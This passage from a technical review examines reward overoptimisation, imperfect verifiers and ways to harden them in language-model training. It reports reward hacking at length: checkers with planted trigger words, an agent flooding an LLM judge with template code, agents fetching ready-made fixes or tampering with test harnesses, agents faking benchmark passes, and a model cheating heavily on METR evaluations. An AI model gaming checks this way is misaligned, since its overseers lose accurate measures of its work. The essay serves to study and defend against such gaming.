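Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score as highly as possible. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a large reward with little divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests, but does not prove, a light-tailed error.

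Light tails make the fall in gold reward harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They conclude that the errors in Gao and colleagues' proxies probably depended on quality. Optimisation may have favoured features that the proxy scored too highly and that lowered true quality. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

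An example of theirs shows how little dependence it takes. True quality V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores candidates exactly if V is below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to all the others. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. A threshold of 1 on the proxy keeps 37% of candidates, with an average true quality of 0.74. A threshold of 4 keeps 1.8%, and their average is only 0.32. Truly excellent candidates almost never reach 4, while ordinary ones with lucky noise sometimes do. (Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit for an ever higher threshold. The limit is in fact 1, because candidates near the top of the noisy range need the least luck, but their point stands, since quality no longer grows without bound.)

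Dependence also explains why heavily optimised policies in the retraining experiment by Wolf and colleagues ended up with gold scores below their starting level. Independent heavy-tailed errors cannot explain this drop, because it requires the outputs that the proxy overrates to be worse than average.

### A ceiling set by the preference data

The formula that Aouad and colleagues proposed for the effect of preference data comes from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. The average gain in gold reward over the starting policy is then at most

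σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain twice, once through the KL budget and once through the data. For the budget, it uses the fact that the starting policy chooses without knowledge of the rewards, so its reward is an ordinary normal draw. A standard inequality relates the average of a quantity under two distributions to the KL divergence between them. Applied here, it gives, for every positive t,

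gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This matches the √KL growth at the start of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves.

The limit from the data comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, so its expected gain is at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). The same argument holds for noisy labels, because they contain no more information than the true rewards.

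With σ = 1 and p = 0.001, 100,000 comparisons give 2pM = 200 and a ceiling of √(2 · log 201), or about 3.26. Ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by 20%, to about 3.90. The data become the tighter limit when the KL budget reaches 5.3 nats with 100,000 comparisons, or 7.6 nats with a million. By the standard best-of-n formula, those budgets correspond to about 545 and 5,400 draws. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information in the data unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

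They also construct a dataset and a proxy that achieve a gain of the same order as the bound, which shows that the bound has the right form. The construction requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means at least 8 million comparisons when p = 0.001, so it does not guarantee that a developer could reach the two ceilings just calculated.

The model's weak point is its assumption that comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third, whereas developers train reward models because they generalise. The parameter p stands in for generalisation, and nobody knows its value for a real system. It therefore makes more sense to test the predicted growth with √log M than the predicted height of the ceiling.

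### The experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested that growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. Each proxy selected from n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. The researchers recorded each proxy's highest average gold reward across all values of n.

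They fitted a + b√log M to ten such peaks in each setting. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was between 0.970 and 0.992 with clean labels and between 0.947 and 0.963 with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with tilting, which reweights sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy score and so imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

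| Curve fitted to the peaks (0.6B proxy, clean labels, best-of-n) | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but is much less decisive between √log M and log M. For the smallest proxy, the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. √log M fitted the larger proxies better when the labels were clean. The two curves are hard to separate because a 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only 40%, and over so short a range both are nearly straight.

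The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so their results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. They didn't train a policy, and they used the gold reward to find each peak. The law therefore describes the best result an ideal audit could select, which a developer with only the proxy might miss.

### Plateau or fall

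If a loop keeps optimising beyond what the data support, whether the gold reward levels off or drops depends on how the proxy scores responses that the data barely cover. The ceiling does not determine which happens, because the gold reward stays below it in both cases.

Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy in their proof, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Under that proxy, any policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward. A larger KL budget can't lower the best achievable proxy reward, so it can't lower the gold reward either, and the gold reward curve levels off. Responses that appear in no comparison get an average score, so optimising the proxy doesn't push the policy towards them.

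A trained reward model has no such guarantee. It extrapolates from its training comparisons and can give an unfamiliar response a far higher score than the evidence warrants. Once the policy has gained all it can from the model's reliable information, further gains in proxy reward come from overrated responses. If those are worse than the responses they replace, gold reward falls. Developers therefore need to know whether they can build proxies that score unfamiliar responses more conservatively.

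### Ensembles of reward models

One approach is to train several reward models and distrust responses that they score differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this with five models trained on the same data from different random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for variance. They optimised a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, using either clean preference labels or labels with 25% flipped.

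With best-of-n and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance between its members removed visible overoptimisation, but averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. The runs stopped at 12,500 draws, or 8.4 nats, so the gold reward might still fall with further optimisation.

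Under PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation on their own and eliminated it when combined with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final reward. Increasing the ensemble from four members to five added little benefit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning on preferences with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. When summaries were chosen by best-of-n, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the starting model's summary in 85.3% of cases with a single proxy, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pretraining ensemble. Under reinforcement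 learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the proxy's rose. This happened most with single proxies and least with pretraining ensembles.

Some failures survived in every ensemble because all the members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves outputs so far from the training data that all the models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction, so they disagree little even when their scores are wrong.

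The evaluators were vulnerable to the same problem. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and it detected less reward hacking under reinforcement learning than a separate language model that was not trained on that data.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, quantify the effect of shared errors. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their average score has variance

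σ² · [1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J].

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more can never reduce it below 0.5σ². If quality and single-model error have equal variances, the regression formula gives an expected true gain, for a proxy gain of 4, of 2 with one model, 2.5 with five and at most 2.67 with any number.

If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner of n draws is overrated on average by at most √(2v·log n), leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt. Here v is the variance of the averaged error in the normal case. With σ = 1, the bound for a single model reaches 3.72 at 1,000 draws. For five models with a correlation of 0.5, it reaches the same value at 100,000 draws, and for an unlimited number of such models, at a million. An ensemble therefore lets a loop optimise further, but correlated errors limit how much further.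 Aouad and colleagues' ceiling does not change, because it covers every way of using the same M comparisons. In their model, an ensemble can only bring the result closer to the ceiling or turn a fall into a plateau.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the ensemble's own scores can reveal a shared error. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists were one point better and the models were right. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can separate the two cases, and that evidence has errors too. With a single outside judge, noise in its scores cannot be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside judges with independent errors solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the two judges work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate language model.

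*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the ensemble with the set of all proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, and trains the policy against the entire set. This protects against errors that no ensemble member reveals, but the developer still needs an outside estimate of how well the proxy correlates with the true reward.

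## Strict and lenient pass/fail verifiers

A verifier that returns only pass or fail cannot produce the extreme scores that make a KL penalty ineffective, but it still passes some bad candidates and rejects some good ones. Whether a stricter verifier increases true progress depends on how many candidates the loop tries.

### Twenty draws and two hundred

Suppose 1% of a model's samples are correct. For each task, the loop draws samples one at a time and returns the first one the verifier accepts, or gives up after n draws. A lenient verifier accepts 95% of correct samples and 5% of wrong ones. A strict verifier accepts 60% of correct samples and 0.5% of wrong ones.

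On each draw, the lenient verifier accepts a correct sample with probability 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 and a wrong one with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, or 0.059 in total. It accepts at least one of 20 samples with probability 1 − 0.941²⁰ = 0.704, so the loop reports 70% of tasks as solved. Of the accepted samples, 0.0095/0.059 = 16.1% are correct, so the loop has actually solved 0.704 × 0.161 = 11.3% of tasks.

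With the strict verifier, a sample is correct and accepted with probability 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495, so the total acceptance probability is 0.01095. With 20 draws per task, the loop reports 1 − 0.98905²⁰ = 19.8% of tasks as solved. Since 54.8% of accepted samples are correct, it has actually solved 10.8% of tasks.

As before, p is the share of correct samples, and a and r are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The verifier accepts a draw with probability A = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a, and

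reported success = 1 − (1 − A)ⁿ

true success = reported success × p(1 − r)/A.

| Draws allowed | Lenient, reported | Lenient, true | Strict, reported | Strict, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 0.95% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 70.4% | 11.3% | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 16.1% | 88.9% | 48.7% |
| no limit | 100% | 16.1% | 100% | 54.8% |

With 20 draws, the two loops have almost the same true success rate, but the lenient one overstates it by 59 percentage points and the strict one by 9. A developer who compared only the reported scores would choose the lenient verifier, and with 200 draws would get only a third as many true successes as with the strict one. The lenient loop accepts a candidate after 17 draws on average, usually a wrong one, and a larger budget cannot help once it has stopped. The strict loop takes 91 draws on average, so it can use the larger budget.

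When n is small, true success is roughly n·p·(1 − r), so false rejections matter and false acceptances hardly do. When n is large, true success approaches the share of accepted samples that are correct, which depends on the ratio (1 − r)/a. That ratio is 19 for the lenient verifier and 120 for the strict one. The lenient loop truly solves more tasks with up to 22 draws, after which the strict loop does. Strictness therefore becomes more valuable as optimiser pressure rises, but the strict loop's reported score still becomes less accurate, with its overstatement growing from 9 points to 40.

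### When errors cluster

These calculations assume that every draw on every task is equally likely to be correct, and that the verifier's mistakes are random across draws. But a real test suite gives the same program the same verdict every time, and its faults are specific to particular tasks.

Suppose the lenient verifier's false acceptances all come from 5% of tasks, whose tests accept any program, while the tests for the other tasks never accept a wrong program. With 200 draws, the loop now truly solves 81% of tasks instead of 16%. Now suppose the strict verifier's false rejections all come from 40% of tasks, whose tests reject every correct solution. With 200 draws, the loop using this verifier truly solves 38% of tasks instead of 49%. The lenient verifier now gives much better results, although neither verifier's average error rates have changed.

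Variation in task difficulty can be more harmful. If 1% of samples are correct because the model always solves 1% of tasks and never solves the rest, no verifier can raise true success above 1%. With 200 draws per task, the lenient loop would still report success on nearly every task and the strict loop on about 64%.

### Resampling against real unit tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied such a loop on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and extended versions of the collections, which add many more tests, as the hidden audit. For each model, they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

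The share of accepted programs that failed the extended tests rose almost linearly as a model's single-sample accuracy fell. For some weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of draws could have closed the gap. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass. Some of this pattern would follow from the formula above anyway, because a lower p makes a larger share of accepted programs wrong even if the tests catch wrong programs from every model equally often.

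Stroebl and colleagues also penalised wrong programs that were accepted. A correct accepted program scored 1, a wrong one scored −c, and a task with no accepted program scored 0. They tried values of c from 0 to 8 and did not penalise computation. The best number of attempts was often below 10, and it could be zero for a weak model when c was above 1.

Independent draws would not produce a small optimum of this kind. If a fixed share q of accepted samples is correct, the expected reward is

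reported success × [q − c(1 − q)].

The bracket does not depend on n, so the loop should either keep drawing indefinitely or never start. The bracket is zero when c = q/(1 − q), which is 0.19 for the lenient verifier in the example and 1.21 for the strict one. Stopping after some finite number of draws is optimal only if q falls as the draws continue. Stroebl and colleagues explain that tasks needing more attempts tend to be harder, and that harder tasks are more prone to false acceptances. Easy tasks leave the loop early, so late acceptances come mostly from tasks on which correct programs are rare.

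The exercises were short and the models date from 2024, so the optimum of fewer than 10 attempts may not hold for current coding agents. The ceiling on accuracy applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong work. Resampling has no such ceiling with a proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof. A false rejection then only means sampling again, unless the checker rejects every correct proof of a statement.

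### Random errors in training

In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a verifier that flips verdicts at random. A correct response earns an average reward of 1 − r and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

(1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r.

With a perfect verifier, this difference would be 1. The training algorithm learns from differences in reward between responses, so adding the same amount to every reward has no effect on average. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by 1 − a − r without changing its average direction.

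The factor is 0.90 for the lenient verifier in the example and 0.595 for the strict one, so the lenient verifier gives the larger training signal even though it does much worse with 200 draws. This is because training depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates, while prolonged resampling depends on their ratio.

Under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, the strict verifier gives a stronger training signal when correct answers are rare, and the lenient one does when they are common. GRPO scores several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a large group with 1% of responses correct, the average correct response ends up 3.8 standard deviations above the average wrong one under the lenient verifier and 5.7 under the strict one. With half the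 responses correct, the gap is 1.8 under the lenient verifier and 1.3 under the strict one.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in this kind of training. Theory predicts that a model learns when the factor 1 − a − r is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative, and experiments on code generation match this prediction. The type of error also matters. In experiments by Rad and colleagues with the factor at 0.3, training reached a score of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

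Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. It reached 75.9% without flips. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty applies.

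### Corrections and appeals

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to correct for known error rates. The backward correction replaces each reward R, which is 0 or 1, with

(R − a)/(1 − a − r).

With the strict verifier, an accepted response then gets a reward of 1.672 and a rejected one gets −0.008. The average reward is exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The method requires both error rates, and when they add up to nearly 1, the small denominator magnifies noise.

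The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate. It gives accepted responses a weight of r and rejected ones a weight of r − 1. The average weight for a correct response is

(1 − r)r + r(r − 1) = 0,

and for a wrong response it is

ar + (1 − a)(r − 1) = −(1 − a − r).

On average, the update leaves correct responses alone and makes wrong ones less likely, which moves the policy in the same direction as rewarding the correct ones.

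Cai and colleagues estimate r during training with an appeals mechanism. A strict rule-based checker marks every answer, and a small language model, TinyV, rechecks a random sample of the rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and TinyV overturns 5 of 70 appealed rejections. At that rate, about 50 of the 700 rejections are false. That makes about 350 correct answers (300 accepted plus 50 wrongly rejected), so r is about 50/350, or 14%. This estimate assumes that every accepted answer is correct.

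The researchers trained four models with real verifiers and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
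| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Using appeals only to overturn rejections lowered average accuracy for three of the four models. Overturning rejections should recover correct answers, but TinyV may also have accepted wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported TinyV's false acceptance rate. Replacing the checker with a language-model judge was worse for every model and left the Llama model at 8.7%, below its starting point.

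The theory does not fully explain why the corrections help. If errors are random, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, and the forward correction does not change its expected direction or scale. The gains must come from something else in the training procedure, such as noise, the way GRPO normalises rewards or the balance between reward and KL penalty.

The corrections also helped when errors were not random. In one test, the false rejection rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the false acceptance rate was 20%. Uncorrected training lowered the smallest Qwen model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. But in another study, the forward correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi,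 no one has tested either correction against false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger.

### Errors that a search can find

A verifier's errors are random if their rate depends only on whether the response is correct. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers by chance, no type of wrong answer is more likely to pass than any other, so a model can learn nothing from the errors. If the verifier accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, the model can learn to write that phrase.

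Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, planted such faults in a checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any response containing the trigger word "python", the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was a response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little from using it. The damage depended on how much the model gained from an average use of the trigger and how often it already produced the trigger, so a low initial error rate does not guarantee safety.

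A fairly high error rate can also be harmless. The original MBPP tests accept about 15% of programs that the extended tests reject, although only about half of those were wrong on inspection. In a study by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Veritas*), training on the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The model had not learned to make more of the errors that the tests missed.

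The number of false acceptances also depends on how the loop searches. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned set of 500 software repairs, an automated attacker making a single attempt found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 18.4% of tasks. When it could keep trying, it succeeded on 28.5%. The tests were the same in both cases, so the extra 10 points came from searching harder. Although a is fixed in the resampling formula, it rises with optimiser pressure when the search learns from its failures, which would lower the lenient loop's ceiling of 16%.

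The proposer's ability also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, whose false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it checked became stronger.

### Tightening a verifier

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier that they tightened after a model defeated it. Gaia2 tests agents in a simulated smartphone, where they send messages, manage calendars and order taxis. The verifier checks each action that changes something against a human-written solution. It requires exact matches for items such as email identifiers and uses a language model to judge whether free text means the same thing.

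During reinforcement learning on search tasks, the agent learned to fill its final message with complicated template code instead of an answer. The code overwhelmed the language model judging the message, which then accepted it. Froger and colleagues added a general check on text style and say that it stopped the exploit, but they give no figures for its effect or how many legitimate messages it rejects.

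In a test on 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs that the full verifier accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct runs. When a language model judged whole runs on its own, 53% of the runs it accepted were correct, and it accepted 83% of the correct runs. These figures imply that the language model accepted about a third of wrong runs, while the full verifier accepted fewer than 1%. The exact checks reduced both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so they made the verifier more accurate as well as stricter. The verifier can still reject reasonable work, for example when the agent sends a message through a different app from the one in the human solution.

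In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) tightened the reward for a coding agent by checking how it had produced its patch. A monitor examined the agent's commands, network access and file edits for signs of shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. The training algorithm penalised flagged runs. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searched recent runs for new shortcuts and added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

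The team had reason to target lookups. Before the monitor was introduced, only 4.3% of runs retrieved a ready-made solution, but 72.3% of those runs passed, compared with 60.0% of all runs. Runs that tampered with the test harness were more common, but only 41.5% of them passed, perhaps because the team had already blocked the easier methods.

On three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of runs that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer watching only that number would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse. The same monitor decided which passes were clean, so the gain in clean passes is not an independent measurement. A pass that used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as clean,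 and the Qwen Team does not report how often the monitor penalised legitimate runs.

### Hardening benchmarks against attack

Developers can use another agent to look for faults in a verifier instead of waiting for an agent to find them during training. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, began by asking leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models succeeded on 323 (16%) without seeing the verifier's code. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and an agent passed by replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

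Their hardening method uses three agents. A hacker tries to cheat, a fixer changes the verifier to block the exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The system keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which gives it an advantage over the agents that the verifier will later judge. Tasks that share testing code also share fixes.

On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code, 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks based on published exploits succeeded before hardening. The hardened verifier blocked all of them, but it also rejected every honest attempt. To save computation, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution never used the standard way of submitting custom code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked it. After another pass relaxed the two faulty restrictions, 98%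 of Gemini's honest attempts passed, as many as before hardening, and the attacks still failed.

Terminal Bench tasks differ more from one another, and the results there were more modest.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77 Terminal Bench tasks | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints that passed | 39.2% | 16.7% |
| Attacks based on known exploits that passed | 50% | 39% |
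| Honest attempts that passed | 76.1% | 65.2% |

In one task, the fixer added a test that compared an agent's calculations with a reference to catch faked results. The test rejected honest solutions that added regularisation, a standard technique. Zhong and colleagues treat the whole 10.9-point fall in honest passes as lost legitimate work. Some of the fall may instead come from honest but incorrect solutions that the old tests accepted.

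The hardened verifier was still better at separating honest attempts from unhinted attacks. Honest attempts went from about twice as likely to pass as unhinted attacks to almost four times as likely, and the difference between the two pass rates grew from 37 to 49 percentage points. Hardening improved both the ratio, which matters for long searches, and the difference, which matters for training. Short searches could still do worse with the hardened verifier, because they depend mostly on how much correct work the verifier accepts.

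The solver is important because models often write tests that are too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 62% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair faulty suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. Another loop, which ran each repair before accepting it, fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

### When the scoring rule changes the result

Strictness also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) says the model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating attempts.

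METR's usual rule counts a run as a failure if the model cheats. Under that rule, GPT-5.6's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Research & Development World reports a third estimate of 71 hours, which METR obtained by discarding those runs. That removed the data for several long tasks and left a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

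The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations, so the scoring rule alone changed the result more than twentyfold. Each rule also makes a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could. Discarding the runs assumes the remaining tasks are a fair sample, although the model may have cheated most on tasks it found hard. All three rules count undetected cheating as success.

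Tests that reject correct work understate progress. The Qwen Team found that some coding tasks built from real software changes had tests that checked for something the instructions never mentioned or required a typo in the output. These flaws were much more common in tasks that the team's model never solved than in tasks it solved often. A score may therefore stop rising because of flawed tests rather than because the model has reached its limit.

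If the tests for 10% of tasks reject every solution that follows the instructions, an agent that relies on the instructions can score at most 90%. A higher score would suggest that the agent had found the expected answers elsewhere, such as in its training data. *The Verification Horizon* reports that removing tasks from training when they had unclear instructions or mismatched tests improved agents' results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

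## How accepted errors spread in training, and what audit labels add

Random verifier errors mostly slow training, but a model can learn to repeat errors that follow a pattern. Moya and colleagues analyse how such errors spread when the verifier stays fixed. They divide a model's responses into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. They assume the verifier never rejects a correct response, so every rejected response is wrong.

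Let p now stand for the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q for the share of accepted responses that are wrong. A response is then correct with probability p(1 − q) and an accepted error with probability pq. Both kinds earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is

p(1 − q) + pq = p.

Training that maximises this reward pushes p up. The error share q does not appear in the objective, so it can rise or fall.

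### When reward rises and correctness falls

Suppose that the verifier accepts 80% of a model's responses, that 30% of the accepted responses are wrong, and that all rejected responses are wrong. Then 56% of all responses are correct. If further training raises the acceptance rate to 90% and the share of accepted responses that are wrong to 45%, only 49.5% of all responses are correct. The acceptance rate has risen by 10 points, while correctness has fallen by 6.5. If the error share had risen only to 35%, correctness would have increased to 58.5%, so a model can improve even as a larger share of its accepted responses is wrong.

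In general,

rate of change of correctness = (1 − q) · (rate of change of p) − p · (rate of change of q).

The first term is the gain in correctness from the verifier accepting more of the model's responses, and the second is the loss as accepted responses shift towards errors. Correctness falls whenever the second term is larger. Moya and colleagues study an idealised form of training, called gradient flow, in which the model's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. In this setting p never falls, and the reward is rising whenever correctness is falling.

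### Two forces on the error share

For each group of responses, the gradient of the logarithm of its probability is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the group more common. Write c, e and r for these directions for correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The reward's own gradient is

p(1 − p) · [(1 − q)c + qe − r].

It pulls the model towards the two accepted groups in proportion to their shares, and away from the rejected one. The error share grows if this pull favours errors over correct responses, which is to say if it has a positive product with e − c. The log odds of an error among accepted responses, log[q/(1 − q)], therefore change at the rate

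p(1 − p) · [(e − c)·(c − r) + q|e − c|²].

The last term is self-reinforcement, and it is never negative. The more common accepted errors are, the more they contribute to the update that makes them more common.

The first term in the bracket, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when learning to give correct responses instead of rejected ones promotes accepted errors even more than correct responses. For example, a coding model that learns to study the visible tests may write better programs, but studying them could help it even more to hard-code the expected outputs. Leakage is negative, and holds the error share down, when correct responses depend on careful work that the accepted errors skip.

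In the simplest case, a model chooses among one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. The leakage is then −1 and |e − c|² is 2, so the bracket equals 2q − 1. The error spreads if it starts out more common than the correct response and recedes if less common.

### Starting from different error shares

Moya and colleagues tested the analysis on a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which the model makes one choice per prompt and receives its reward immediately. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected responses. Four numerical features described each response, and all prompts shared the same parameters. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of the model's choices.

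Leakage started at −1 and self-reinforcement at 4q, so the error share should grow from the start only if q exceeds 0.25.

| Starting error share q | Sum of the two forces at the start | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | rose |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | fell throughout |

The reward rose in all three runs. At the start of the third run, rising acceptance raised correctness by 0.031 per unit of training time, while the shift towards errors lowered it by 0.037. In the second run, the shift was at first too slow to cancel the gains, but self-reinforcement grew while leakage stayed near −1. A small neural network that learned its own features produced the same three patterns.

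The rejected responses also affected the result. Moya and colleagues changed only the features of the rejected responses, keeping q at 0.3 and the verifier's verdicts the same. Correctness began to fall almost immediately with leakage at +1, but rose over the whole range plotted with leakage at −3. Even a developer who knew exactly how many errors the verifier accepted would not have known whether correctness would rise or fall.

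### Errors that many prompts share

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a hypothetical case in which training reaches the exact optimum of a reward with a KL penalty. Training would then multiply the probability of every accepted response to a given prompt by the same factor, so correct answers and accepted errors would keep their original proportions. Real training, however, takes small steps on parameters that all prompts share, so an update for one prompt changes the answers to others.

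One experiment used a network with about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. The verifier accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer for each of 64 prompts. When every prompt had its own wrong answer, training cut the average error share from about 13% to 2.5%. Training on prompts where the verifier rejected a particular wrong answer lowered that answer's probability on all prompts, including the one where the verifier accepted it. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 prompts, no prompt had this effect. The error share averaged 16% at the end, with wide variation between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose by about 60 percentage points. Giving each prompt its own copy of the network removed the difference between shared and separate wrong answers.

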